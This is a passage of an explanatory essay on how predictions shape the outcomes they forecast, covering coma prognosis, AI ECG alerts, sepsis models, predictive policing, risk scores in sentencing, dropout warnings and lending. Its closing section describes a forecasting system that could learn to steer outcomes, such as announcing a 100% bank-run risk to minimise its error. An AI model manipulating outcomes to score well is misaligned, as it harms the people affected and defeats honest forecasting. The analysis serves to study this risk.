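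How long patients are given to wake also matters. Kim, Oh and Lim (2026), in *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, studied 213 patients at a Seoul hospital who were still in a coma after 72 hours. Twenty (9%) woke later, typically after 4.4 days. Of the 19 late wakers the researchers could follow for six months, 14 were doing well by then. The researchers accept that some of the patients who never woke might have done so with more time.

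These studies suggest that a poor prognosis changes few outcomes when a patient has two or more clear warning signs and doctors have waited long enough. It could change many more when the outlook is uncertain. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (2023) reports that doctors at one centre limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. If such patients would recover as often as the 340 Korean patients without two warning signs, limiting treatment for 33 of every 100 would prevent about 10 good recoveries. This estimate is probably too high, because doctors may have limited treatment for patients who had other serious illnesses or would not have wanted to continue.

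### What AI adds to these forecasts

Almost all the forecasts in these studies came from doctors or simple rules, so the studies do not measure the influence of AI. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) write in *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest* that some machine-learning models appear to predict outcomes after cardiac arrest better than traditional scores, but that systematic evidence for them has been lacking. Any model trained on ordinary hospital records also learns from deaths that followed the withdrawal of life support, so its apparent advantage over a traditional score could come partly from better predicting which patients doctors will take off life support.

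AI could also spread a mistake further than a pessimistic doctor, who affects the patients of one hospital. A widely used model could affect patients in hundreds of hospitals and then be trained on their deaths. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which they argue would make AI forecasts only as self-fulfilling as those of doctors. But patients whose treatment continued usually looked stronger, so a model trained mainly on them would overestimate the others' chances of survival.

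Elmer and colleagues propose using specialists' estimates to fill in the missing outcomes. This would stop a model from treating every death after withdrawal as inevitable, but the filled-in outcomes would be opinions. In 46% of their cases, the specialists' answers were at least two steps apart on a seven-step scale. If a model were trained on the average answer, a doctor reading its score would not see this disagreement.

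### An alert that prevents the deaths it predicts

In Taiwan, a prediction of death had the opposite effect. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk of death. It classed patients as high-risk if their score was above the 95th percentile of a reference population. For a random half of the patients, the doctor received a text message within minutes if the patient was high-risk. For the other half, the hidden-score group, doctors did not see the scores until the trial was over.

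Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the other group died. Almost all of the difference was among high-risk patients. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, gives their death rates as 16% with alerts and 23% without. The table shows the results per 1,000 patients, calculated from these published percentages.

| Per 1,000 patients | Scores hidden | Alerts sent |
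|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 86 | 89 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (23%) | 14 (16%) |
| Deaths among the others | 23 | 22 |
| AUC of the high-risk label | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The alerts prevented about 7 deaths for every 100 high-risk patients, which lowered the software's AUC from 0.70 to 0.66. The higher figure measures the software's predictive ability.

This is strong evidence that the alerts changed outcomes, although the size of the effect is less certain. The best estimate is a 31% reduction in the death rate among high-risk patients, but allowing for chance, it could have been from 10% to 47%. The same doctors treated both groups, so the alerts may have influenced the care of patients in the comparison group too, making the measured effect too small. But the researchers had asked the doctors to take the alerts seriously, and doctors in ordinary practice might ignore more alerts. Some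 of the researchers could also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

It is not clear how the alerts saved lives. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the other group. This difference accounts for about 2 of the 7 percentage points by which deaths fell, so most of the prevented deaths had other causes. In Merschel (2023), *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, the cardiologist Rohan Khera, who was not involved in the trial, suggests that patients may have benefited because doctors spent more time with them and did more tests. If he is right, alerts about randomly chosen patients might also have saved some lives. The trial did not include such a group, so it cannot separate the value of the prediction from the value of extra attention.

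Other alerts have had no such effect. In another randomised trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, software looked for signs that the heart was pumping too little blood. Doctors who received its results ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of patients, compared with 17.3% in the other group, and death rates were similar, at 4.3% and 4.5%. Because the alerts did not lead to more ultrasounds, their failure to reduce deaths is not surprising. Success like that in Taiwan has been uncommon. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, Lin and colleagues' trial was the only randomised trial whose main result was a reduction in deaths.

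### When a forecast becomes a target

A dispute over nursing-home care in the United States concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used it for people in Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public health insurance for older Americans.

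In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the nH Predict tool to override doctors and stop paying for care that patients still needed. They also allege that more than 90% of the denials patients appeal are overturned, and infer from this that the tool has an error rate of about 90%. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

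The alleged error rate is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only denials that were appealed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would go unreviewed, and people probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which makes this another example of selective labels.

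The best evidence that the forecasts influenced care is a November 2023 news report in STAT by Casey Ross and Bob Herman. Citing internal documents and former employees, they reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the tool predicted, and later within 1%. If so, the forecast was also a target, and comparing it with the actual length of stay would provide little evidence of how much care patients needed.

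Suppose the tool predicts 17 days for each of 100 patients. Half need 14 days of care and half need 26. The insurer stops paying on day 17, and the patients who still need care go home because they cannot afford to stay.

| | Care needed | Recorded stay if the insurer pays for what is needed | Recorded stay if payment stops on day 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
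| 50 patients | 26 days | 26 days | 17 days |
| Average error of the forecast | | 6 days | 1.5 days |

Stopping payment makes the forecast look four times as accurate, even though half of the patients lose nine days of care they needed. If staff also kept the other patients until day 17, the error would be zero. The same approach could make a forecast of 10 days look just as accurate. To test whether the forecast matched patients' needs, researchers would have to examine an outcome the insurer does not control, such as whether patients fell or returned to hospital after going home.

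In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The remaining claims depend mainly on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policies that clinical staff would make coverage decisions. A court could settle that question without determining how accurate nH Predict is or how many patients it affected.

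### When a model detects what doctors already suspect

A model can also look accurate because its data reflect what the treating doctors already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis, for example, usually orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, and the order appears in the patient's record. Software that uses the record can then raise an alert without detecting anything the doctor missed.

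Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900, and a model gives a high score to every patient with an order and a low score to everyone else. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 90% and its AUC is 0.85. But before doctors order any cultures, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.50. The scores did not influence any outcome, so the model would be just as accurate in a group of patients whose scores were hidden from doctors. It would still be useless to the doctors, because they already suspected sepsis in every patient it flagged.

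Epic, whose medical records software many American hospitals use, sells a widely used sepsis model. Fahad Kamran and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested its first version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model's AUC was 0.87 when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and about 0.5 when they used only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore seems to have come from information that appeared after doctors had begun to act.

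Epic has since released a second version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024, while the software was running silently. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the stays.

The model's measured performance depended heavily on the researchers' method. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The usual method counts each patient once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for a patient who never had it, the highest score from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When the researchers instead checked at every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

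Tuttle and colleagues explain that the usual method ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis had before the eight-hour window. It also gives a higher figure because most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which left little time for false alarms. Neither problem comes from influence or from doctors' suspicions. The lower figure may not apply everywhere, because an earlier study of four hospital systems found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 with a similar hour-by-hour method.

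Doctors' suspicions may still have helped the second version. Tuttle and colleagues recorded sepsis when a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient had clearly worsened, so two of the three criteria are doctors' decisions. When the model raised an alert before sepsis, it typically did so only two hours earlier, when some doctors may already have been worried. The researchers did not repeat the test using only scores from before the first order, so it is unclear how many cases the model flagged before doctors noticed them.

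The definition could also make the model self-fulfilling once doctors see its alerts. If a patient gets worse because of a bleed, an alert might lead the doctor to order a culture and antibiotics just in case. The patient would then meet all three criteria, and the hospital would record a correct prediction of sepsis in somebody who never had an infection. Alerts that helped doctors prevent sepsis would lower measured accuracy, and comparing accuracy before and after the alerts were switched on would show only the combined effect.

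### What the intensive-care review establishes

In a 2025 review of feedback loops in intensive care, Balcarcel and colleagues explain how predictions can become self-fulfilling or self-defeating. They note that, despite much research, few models have been shown to improve outcomes for intensive-care patients. They are right to argue that accuracy in use is a poor guide to a model's benefit, and the trial in Taiwan is an example.

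The review does not measure how often feedback loops occur or how much harm they do. Its two main examples, about ECMO and sepsis, are invented. Like the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, they show only what could happen.

In their review, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend that hospitals record how often staff follow a model's advice, which would make it easier to find real cases of predictions changing outcomes. If a model that predicts kidney injury seems to become less accurate while doctors are following most of its recommendations, the treatment may be working. If they are ignoring the recommendations, prevention is unlikely to explain the decline, and the model itself may be at fault. These records would be equally useful for predictions that lead doctors to withhold treatment. A hospital that recorded every patient refused ECMO because of a score, and every similar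 patient who received it anyway, could begin to estimate how many deaths among the refused patients were avoidable.

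## How far predictions shape outcomes in policing, courts, schools, welfare and lending

A city's count of crimes, unlike a hospital's count of deaths, depends on how hard people look, because police discover many offences only where they send officers. If police send more officers to an area because of a crime forecast, recorded crime there can rise and make the forecast appear accurate, even if no one commits an extra offence. In courts, schools, welfare offices and banks, a prediction usually fulfils itself only if the score changes how officials treat a person and that treatment changes what the person does.

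### When patrols follow recorded crime

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, Lum reports in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary published by the human rights research group HRDAG. Yet estimates based on public-health data suggested that drug use was common across much of the city. When the researchers simulated officers finding extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it recommended the same places more and more strongly.

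*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this loop with a model of two districts. Each day a police department sends an officer to one of them, and the more crime it has recorded in a district, the more likely it is to choose that district. The officer can record crime only in the district they visit.

As a simplified example, suppose a department has 1,000 patrols a month, and a patrol finds a crime 11% of the time in district A and 10% of the time in district B. The department splits patrols evenly in the first month, then divides each month's patrols in proportion to the crimes it recorded in each district the month before.

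| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 524 | 476 | 58 | 48 |
| 11 | 722 | 278 | 79 | 28 |
| 26 | 915 | 85 | 101 | 8 |
| 51 | 992 | 8 | 109 | 1 |

By month 11, A has almost three times as much recorded crime as B, though its actual crime rate is only a tenth higher. The forecast also looks accurate, because the department expected 72% of recorded crime to be in A and 74% was. If the two districts had equal crime rates, the records would never correct an uneven start, so a department that began with 600 patrols in A and 400 in B would keep that split indefinitely.

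Ensign and colleagues prove that in their model all patrols eventually go to the district with more crime, however small the gap. This can take a very long time because their basic model never discards old records. If the crime rates are 11% in district A and 10% in district B, recorded crime in B would have to grow more than 10,000-fold before A's share of patrols reached 72%. A system that learns only from recent records, as PredPol did in their simulations using a 180-day window, can drift much faster.

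Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In one comparison based on the Oakland data, the busiest district should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them when the records included only officers' discoveries. If residents' reports count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the district about 60%. But the formula assumes that residents report the same share of crime everywhere. When the researchers simulated PredPol, the problem persisted even with many reports from residents.

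Their remedy is to discard some records from heavily patrolled places. In month 11 of the example, 72% of patrols go to A and 28% to B. If the department keeps 28% of the crimes it discovers in A and 72% of those it discovers in B, it has about 22 records from A and 20 from B, the correct ratio of 11 to 10. This works if patrols in both districts are equally good at finding crime.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

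Police never used Lum and Isaac's results to patrol Oakland. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, points out that their study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. Another objection is that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide a second measure of it, and that the feedback loop would arise even if the first records were representative.

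A randomised trial in Los Angeles provides some evidence from real patrols. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came, at random, from either an algorithm or the division's own crime analyst.

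Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of those arrested whichever map officers used. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on days when they used the algorithm's map, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per 100 crimes were similar under both maps in two divisions and lower with the algorithm's map in the third (8.5 compared with 14.9).

The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, but much weaker evidence against a runaway loop. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so the extra arrests did not feed back into it. The analysts also sent officers to places where they expected crime, so the comparison does not show what patrols without any forecast would have recorded. Because both maps covered the same divisions, any gradual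 distortion of the records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if police train such a system on arrests, or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

Patrols can also make a crime forecast self-defeating by preventing some of the crimes it predicts. An average amount of patrol time was associated with a 7.4% fall in crime with the algorithm's maps and a 3.5% fall with the analysts' maps. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the trial was too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols really prevent 7 of every 100 burglaries, victims will report fewer and the forecast will look slightly too high.

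### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of the 426 people it considered most at risk from gun violence. The software behind the list counted how often police had arrested a person together with somebody who was later killed, or with one of the victim's associates. The department wanted to prevent shootings.

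*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the next year, the researchers detected no difference in how likely the two groups were to become victims of a shooting or a murder. But police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest listed people for a shooting.

Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the list. In 69% of the presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned it. Most districts told officers to make contact with listed people, but the researchers found no sign that this extra contact led to the arrests. They suggest instead, drawing on an explanation from the police department, that officers looked through the list for suspects when a shooting occurred.

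If that is right, the list made its own predictions look better without affecting who fired a gun. Someone who judged it by arrests for shootings would count 9 successes among the 426 people. If listing multiplied arrests by 2.88, only about 3 of the 9 would have happened without the list. By contrast, the 3 listed people who were murdered would have been recorded as murder victims whether or not the police had a list.

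The evidence for this effect is thin. It rests on 9 arrests of listed people and 5 in the matched comparison group, and allowing for chance, the true multiple could be from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested five outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Police staff decided who went on the list by reviewing the software's scores and using police intelligence, so they may have chosen people they already suspected of violence, some of whom would have been arrested anyway.

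Court records provide a further check because courts can reject police accusations. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis, compared people who narrowly met or narrowly missed the criteria for Chicago's pilot list. Courts were 2.07 times as likely to acquit the eligible people of all charges, and people with earlier drug arrests drove this result. This is consistent with police arresting eligible people on weaker evidence. If so, a list could look accurate when researchers count arrests but considerably worse when they count convictions.

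The software's developers later said that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. Saunders and colleagues report this figure without testing it. If "involved" includes arrests, some of the improvement could come from how police used the list.

### From a high score to a longer sentence

Police can make a prediction come true by looking harder for crime, while a judge does so, if at all, through a longer chain of events. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) argue in *Making a Murderer* that risk scores can cause crime because a high score leads to custody or a longer sentence, and custody makes the person more likely to reoffend.

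In a hypothetical case, an 18-year-old called Terrell with no criminal record is caught with drugs he meant to sell. Software gives him a high risk score, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. Another prisoner extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who owes the gang money. The software's prediction was correct, but he would not have killed anyone if the judge had given him probation.

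The first step resembles what happened to Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high risk. The report with his scores included a warning to the court not to use them to decide on probation or the severity of the sentence. The judge still listed the risk assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

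When Loomis challenged the sentence, the trial court replied that the scores had only corroborated its findings and that it would have imposed the same sentence without them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen object that the court should instead have asked what sentence it would have imposed if the scores had been low. They are right that this comparison is the one that matters for judging the scores' influence, since a judge who would be strict without any score might still hesitate after seeing a low one.

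In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence and allowed courts to consider COMPAS scores as one factor among many. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) explains that the ruling also requires a warning to accompany such scores. A warning may make judges more careful, but they cannot learn from it how much of a score's accuracy comes from earlier sentences.

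### Do scores change sentences?

Loomis's case shows only that one judge mentioned a score. Virginia offers broader evidence because it introduced risk scores for sentencing across the state. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges there changed their sentences in response to the scores but often departed from the recommendations. A 2019 version of the study also found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

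This can be true even though a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk assessment had little or no effect on incarceration rates in Kentucky and Virginia. If 50 defendants each serve three months more because of their scores and another 50 each serve three months less, the total time in prison stays the same even though the scores changed all 100 sentences.

The same cancellation makes it hard to detect self-fulfilment from overall reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the new sentences reduced it. Suppose longer sentences raised reoffending among 1,000 people with high scores from 50% to 53%, and shorter ones lowered it among 1,000 people with low scores from 20% to 17%. The total would stay at 700 reoffenders, but the scores would look more accurate than they were. To test for this, researchers would have to compare reoffending before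 and after the reform separately for people with high and low scores.

### Does custody cause crime?

For the second step, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies in which people sent to prison reoffended more than similar people who received a suspended sentence or community service. They also cite studies that found harm from short pretrial detention. Such effects are plausible because people in prison can lose their homes, jobs and family ties, and can meet other offenders. But where researchers simply matched people on their records, the difference in reoffending may arise because judges imprisoned those who seemed more dangerous in court.

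Comparisons of lenient and strict judges avoid much of this problem, and their results differ from place to place. Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues (2020) found in *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment* that prison in Norway made people less likely to reoffend, especially those who had no job beforehand. Michael Mueller-Smith found that it made people more likely to reoffend in Harris County, Texas. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) studied detention before trial in Philadelphia and Miami and found that people committed less crime while detained but more afterwards, with no clear net effect.

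A high score that leads to prison is therefore more likely to come true where prison raises reoffending, but would be less likely to come true in a system like Norway's, where prison lowers it. A score's apparent accuracy also depends on when new offences start being counted. Someone in prison cannot burgle a house, so counting from the day of the sentence makes a high score look too pessimistic, while counting from release leaves out this effect.

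Even if high scores send more people to prison and prison makes them more likely to reoffend, the combined effect across all defendants is small unless both effects are strong. Suppose a high score raises the chance of prison by 10 percentage points, and prison raises the chance of reoffending by 10 points. Of 1,000 defendants with high scores, 100 extra people go to prison and 10 extra people reoffend. If 600 of the 1,000 reoffend, 590 would have done so anyway. Doubling both effects would raise the 10 extra reoffenders to 40. Effects of this size would hardly change the tool's measured accuracy, but they would matter a great deal to the victims and to the people imprisoned because of a score.

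### Old sentences in new scores

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also describe how earlier judges' beliefs can get into a score before anybody uses it. They imagine that courts have been especially likely to imprison people with blue hair, even though having blue hair has nothing to do with crime.

Suppose courts imprison 80 of 100 defendants with blue hair and 20 of 100 without it, and give the rest probation. Suppose also that 50% of people reoffend after prison and 20% after probation.

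| | Blue hair | Other hair |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended after prison | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Reoffended after probation | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Reoffended in total | 44% | 26% |

A model trained on the totals predicts a 44% risk for people with blue hair and 26% for everyone else. If courts use its scores as they used their own prejudice, its predictions will keep coming true. Within each row, though, hair colour makes no difference, so the whole pattern comes from the sentences courts imposed.

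In real records, hidden reasons for a sentence can make this check misleading, and Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept that their method is crude. They want developers to predict reoffending separately for prison and for probation, and they knew of no tool that did so. The makers of COMPAS say that an older British score, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, strongly influenced their work. The creators of that scale had said that it ignored any effect of the sentence on reoffending.

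Few studies directly test the full chain from score to sentence to new offence. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) complain in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that fairness researchers have paid a lot of attention to bias in algorithms but little to predictions that shape the world. The bail trial in Dane County had a suitable design, but the advice changed so few of the judge's decisions that a similar trial would need a great many defendants to measure the effect of those changes on new offences.

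### A dropout warning with little effect

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Every year the system estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil, including test results, family income and race. It then labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. About two thirds of districts regularly looked at the results.

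In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils who had received a risk score in eighth grade. The scores had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. On their own, these figures are consistent with either foresight or schools giving up on pupils labelled high risk.

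To separate the two, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs. The cut-off for the high-risk label was an estimated graduation chance of about 75.5%.

| Change of label | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

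If the high-risk label had any effect, it probably helped pupils graduate, as the state intended. A self-fulfilling label would reduce pupils' chances of graduating, but the lower end of the interval suggests that, near the cut-off, a high-risk label is unlikely to have lowered the graduation rate by more than about 2 percentage points relative to a moderate-risk one.

These figures can be used to estimate how much the high-risk label's influence on graduation could have added to the system's accuracy. About 11% of pupils had a high-risk label and 6% a moderate one. The three labels alone give an AUC of about 0.76. If the high-risk label had lowered graduation by 2 points for everyone who received it, the AUC without that influence would have been about 0.75. If it had raised graduation by 4.8 points, the AUC without it would have been about 0.77. In either case, almost all of the accuracy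 would be foresight, though this assumes that the label had a similar effect on pupils far from the cut-off.

The study does not rule out an effect of the label. The interval includes gains of more than 10 points, and even a 5-point gain would be large, about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. The comparison also misses any effect the system had on all pupils alike, such as by making teachers more aware of dropout in general.

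Schools had little reason to react strongly. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave them no firm rules on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record how they responded. Staff may also have learned little from the label. Perdomo and colleagues found that the state could pick out a group of pupils just as suitable for extra help using only facts about schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of all the state's dropouts, and their staff presumably knew that many of their pupils were at risk. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings about whole schools would also be easier to act on.

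Two randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere are consistent with this. Perdomo and colleagues describe one by the US Department of Education in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. The second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to measure the effect on most pupils' graduation.

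Wisconsin's scores were poorly calibrated, and officials could have mistaken the error for proof that warnings had worked. Among white pupils with an 80% graduation rate, the typical score gave only about a 35% chance of graduating. If a label changes the graduation rate by about 5 percentage points, it cannot explain a gap of 45, so most of the gap must have been error in the scores. The error was smaller for non-white pupils, whose scores were about 60% at the same graduation rate. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have put non-white pupils behind white pupils whose real risk was no higher.

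### Training places and interest rates

A student labelled as a dropout risk gets extra help only if the school has some to offer. Employment offices have training places to give out, so their decisions can affect outcomes more. In the Swiss records that Zezulka and Genin discuss, high-risk jobseekers were less likely to get the most effective training.

That pattern would make a forecast of long-term unemployment partly self-fulfilling. In the earlier example, training cuts the risk from 70% to 50%. If an office used to train 40 of every 100 high-risk jobseekers, 62 of the 100 would stay unemployed. If it now trained only 10 because the jobseekers' scores were high, 68 would. The 70% forecast would look more accurate because 6 more people stayed unemployed.

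The Swiss evidence supports only part of this chain. It shows who got training and who was likely to benefit, but not that a risk score caused the unequal access. People with high scores may have missed out because they spoke too little German or French for a course, or because caseworkers preferred candidates who seemed likely to succeed. A score could then reinforce the pattern, or reverse it if the office offered places to people with high scores first.

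There is better evidence in lending about the last step, from the lender's action to the borrower's default. Banks often charge people with poor credit scores higher interest rates. These borrowers may default more often because of the higher rate or because of the kind of person who accepts it. In *Observing Unobservables* (2009), Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman separated these explanations in an experiment with a South African lender. The lender sent past customers letters offering loans at randomly chosen interest rates, then told some of those who accepted that they would pay less than the rate in the letter.

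The table uses made-up default rates to show how the design works.

| Rate in the letter | Rate the borrower paid | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 15% |
| High | Low | 13% |
| Low | Low | 11% |

Borrowers in the top two rows accepted the same offer, so they should be similar on average, and the 2-point difference between them is the effect of paying more. Borrowers in the bottom two rows paid the same rate but accepted different offers, so the 2-point difference between them reflects who was willing to borrow at a high rate. An ordinary credit record would show only the top and bottom rows, which differ by 4 points.

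In the real experiment, some borrowers also learned that they could get cheap loans in future if they kept up their repayments. This promise clearly reduced default, but the evidence that a higher interest rate itself caused default was weaker. The experiment therefore shows that borrowers' behaviour responds to the terms of a loan, which is necessary for a credit score to be self-fulfilling, but it gives only limited support to the idea that high interest rates push many people into default. The loans were small, short-term and expensive, and the borrowers had used the lender before. A few extra percentage points of interest on a 25-year mortgage could have a much larger effect.

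Refusing a loan is the stronger action, but it leaves no repayments to check. Any harm it does to the applicant's finances can appear only in someone else's records, such as another lender's or a landlord's.

### What makes a field prone to self-fulfilling scores

| Use of the score | Action that follows | Likely direction of influence | Who records the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol maps | More patrols | Raises the count of crimes that officers discover; may lower the count of crimes that victims report | Police, often prompted by victims |
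| Chicago's list | More contact with police; use as a list of suspects | More arrests; no clear effect on who got shot | Police, with courts as a later check |
| Sentencing | Somewhat longer sentences | More or less reoffending, depending on the prison system | Police and courts |
| Dropout warnings | Extra help where schools have it | Probably fewer dropouts, if there is any effect | Schools |
| Jobseekers' risk scores | More or less training, depending on the office | Either | Employment offices |
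| Credit scores | Higher rates or refusal | Perhaps more default at higher rates; nothing to record after refusal | Lenders |

A severe action such as prison does not necessarily make a score self-fulfilling, because it can either raise or lower reoffending. Even a mild action can make a score self-fulfilling if the people who act on the score also control what gets recorded. Officers in Chicago, for example, could raise the number of arrests by looking first at the people on the list, without changing anyone's behaviour.

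Lenders record the outcome of their own decisions too, but they have less room for interpretation, because a borrower either made the payment or did not. Schools fall in between, because a teacher can grade a pupil labelled high-risk more generously.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing an outcome recorded by someone other than the people using the score. For a list like Chicago's, they could count hospital admissions for gunshot wounds as well as arrests. For patrol maps, they could use surveys that ask residents about crimes they have suffered, and for dropout warnings, they could use an externally marked exam. These measures would show whether the behaviour itself had changed, but not whether the score caused the change.

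## Whether systems trained for accuracy learn to steer outcomes

Any influence Wisconsin's dropout software had on outcomes was a side effect of how schools used its scores. Nobody designed it to make its own predictions come true. The danger is different if training itself rewards influence, because a system could then learn to give whichever forecast makes outcomes easiest to predict.

Suppose a developer trains a mortality model once, on records from 2015 to 2020. The training cannot favour a model for its effect on patients in 2026, because the records don't include that effect. Now suppose the developer gives 20 versions of the model to 20 hospitals and, after a year, keeps the version with the highest measured accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, withholding a useful treatment raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. If only one version led doctors to withhold a useful treatment, the developer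 might well keep that version without knowing why it did best.

### Why honest forecasts stop paying

A *proper scoring rule* is a scoring method that gives an honest forecast the best average score, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error, where lower is better, is an example. If the chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 0%. Let S(p, q) be the average score for announcing p when the real chance is q, with higher scores being better. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best score.

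If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its true probability is q, the average squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². A weather forecaster cannot change q and can reduce the error only by bringing p closer to q. A forecaster whose announcement changes q can also reduce the first term, by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a risk of p, the real risk becomes

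p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Announced risk of a run | Real risk | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be honest, in the sense that it would match the real risk of a bank run once readers had seen it. But a forecast of 100% gives the lowest error, and it makes a run almost certain. If training had pushed a system towards the lowest error in use, that system would ruin a bank whose risk would have been 10% with a forecast of 10%.

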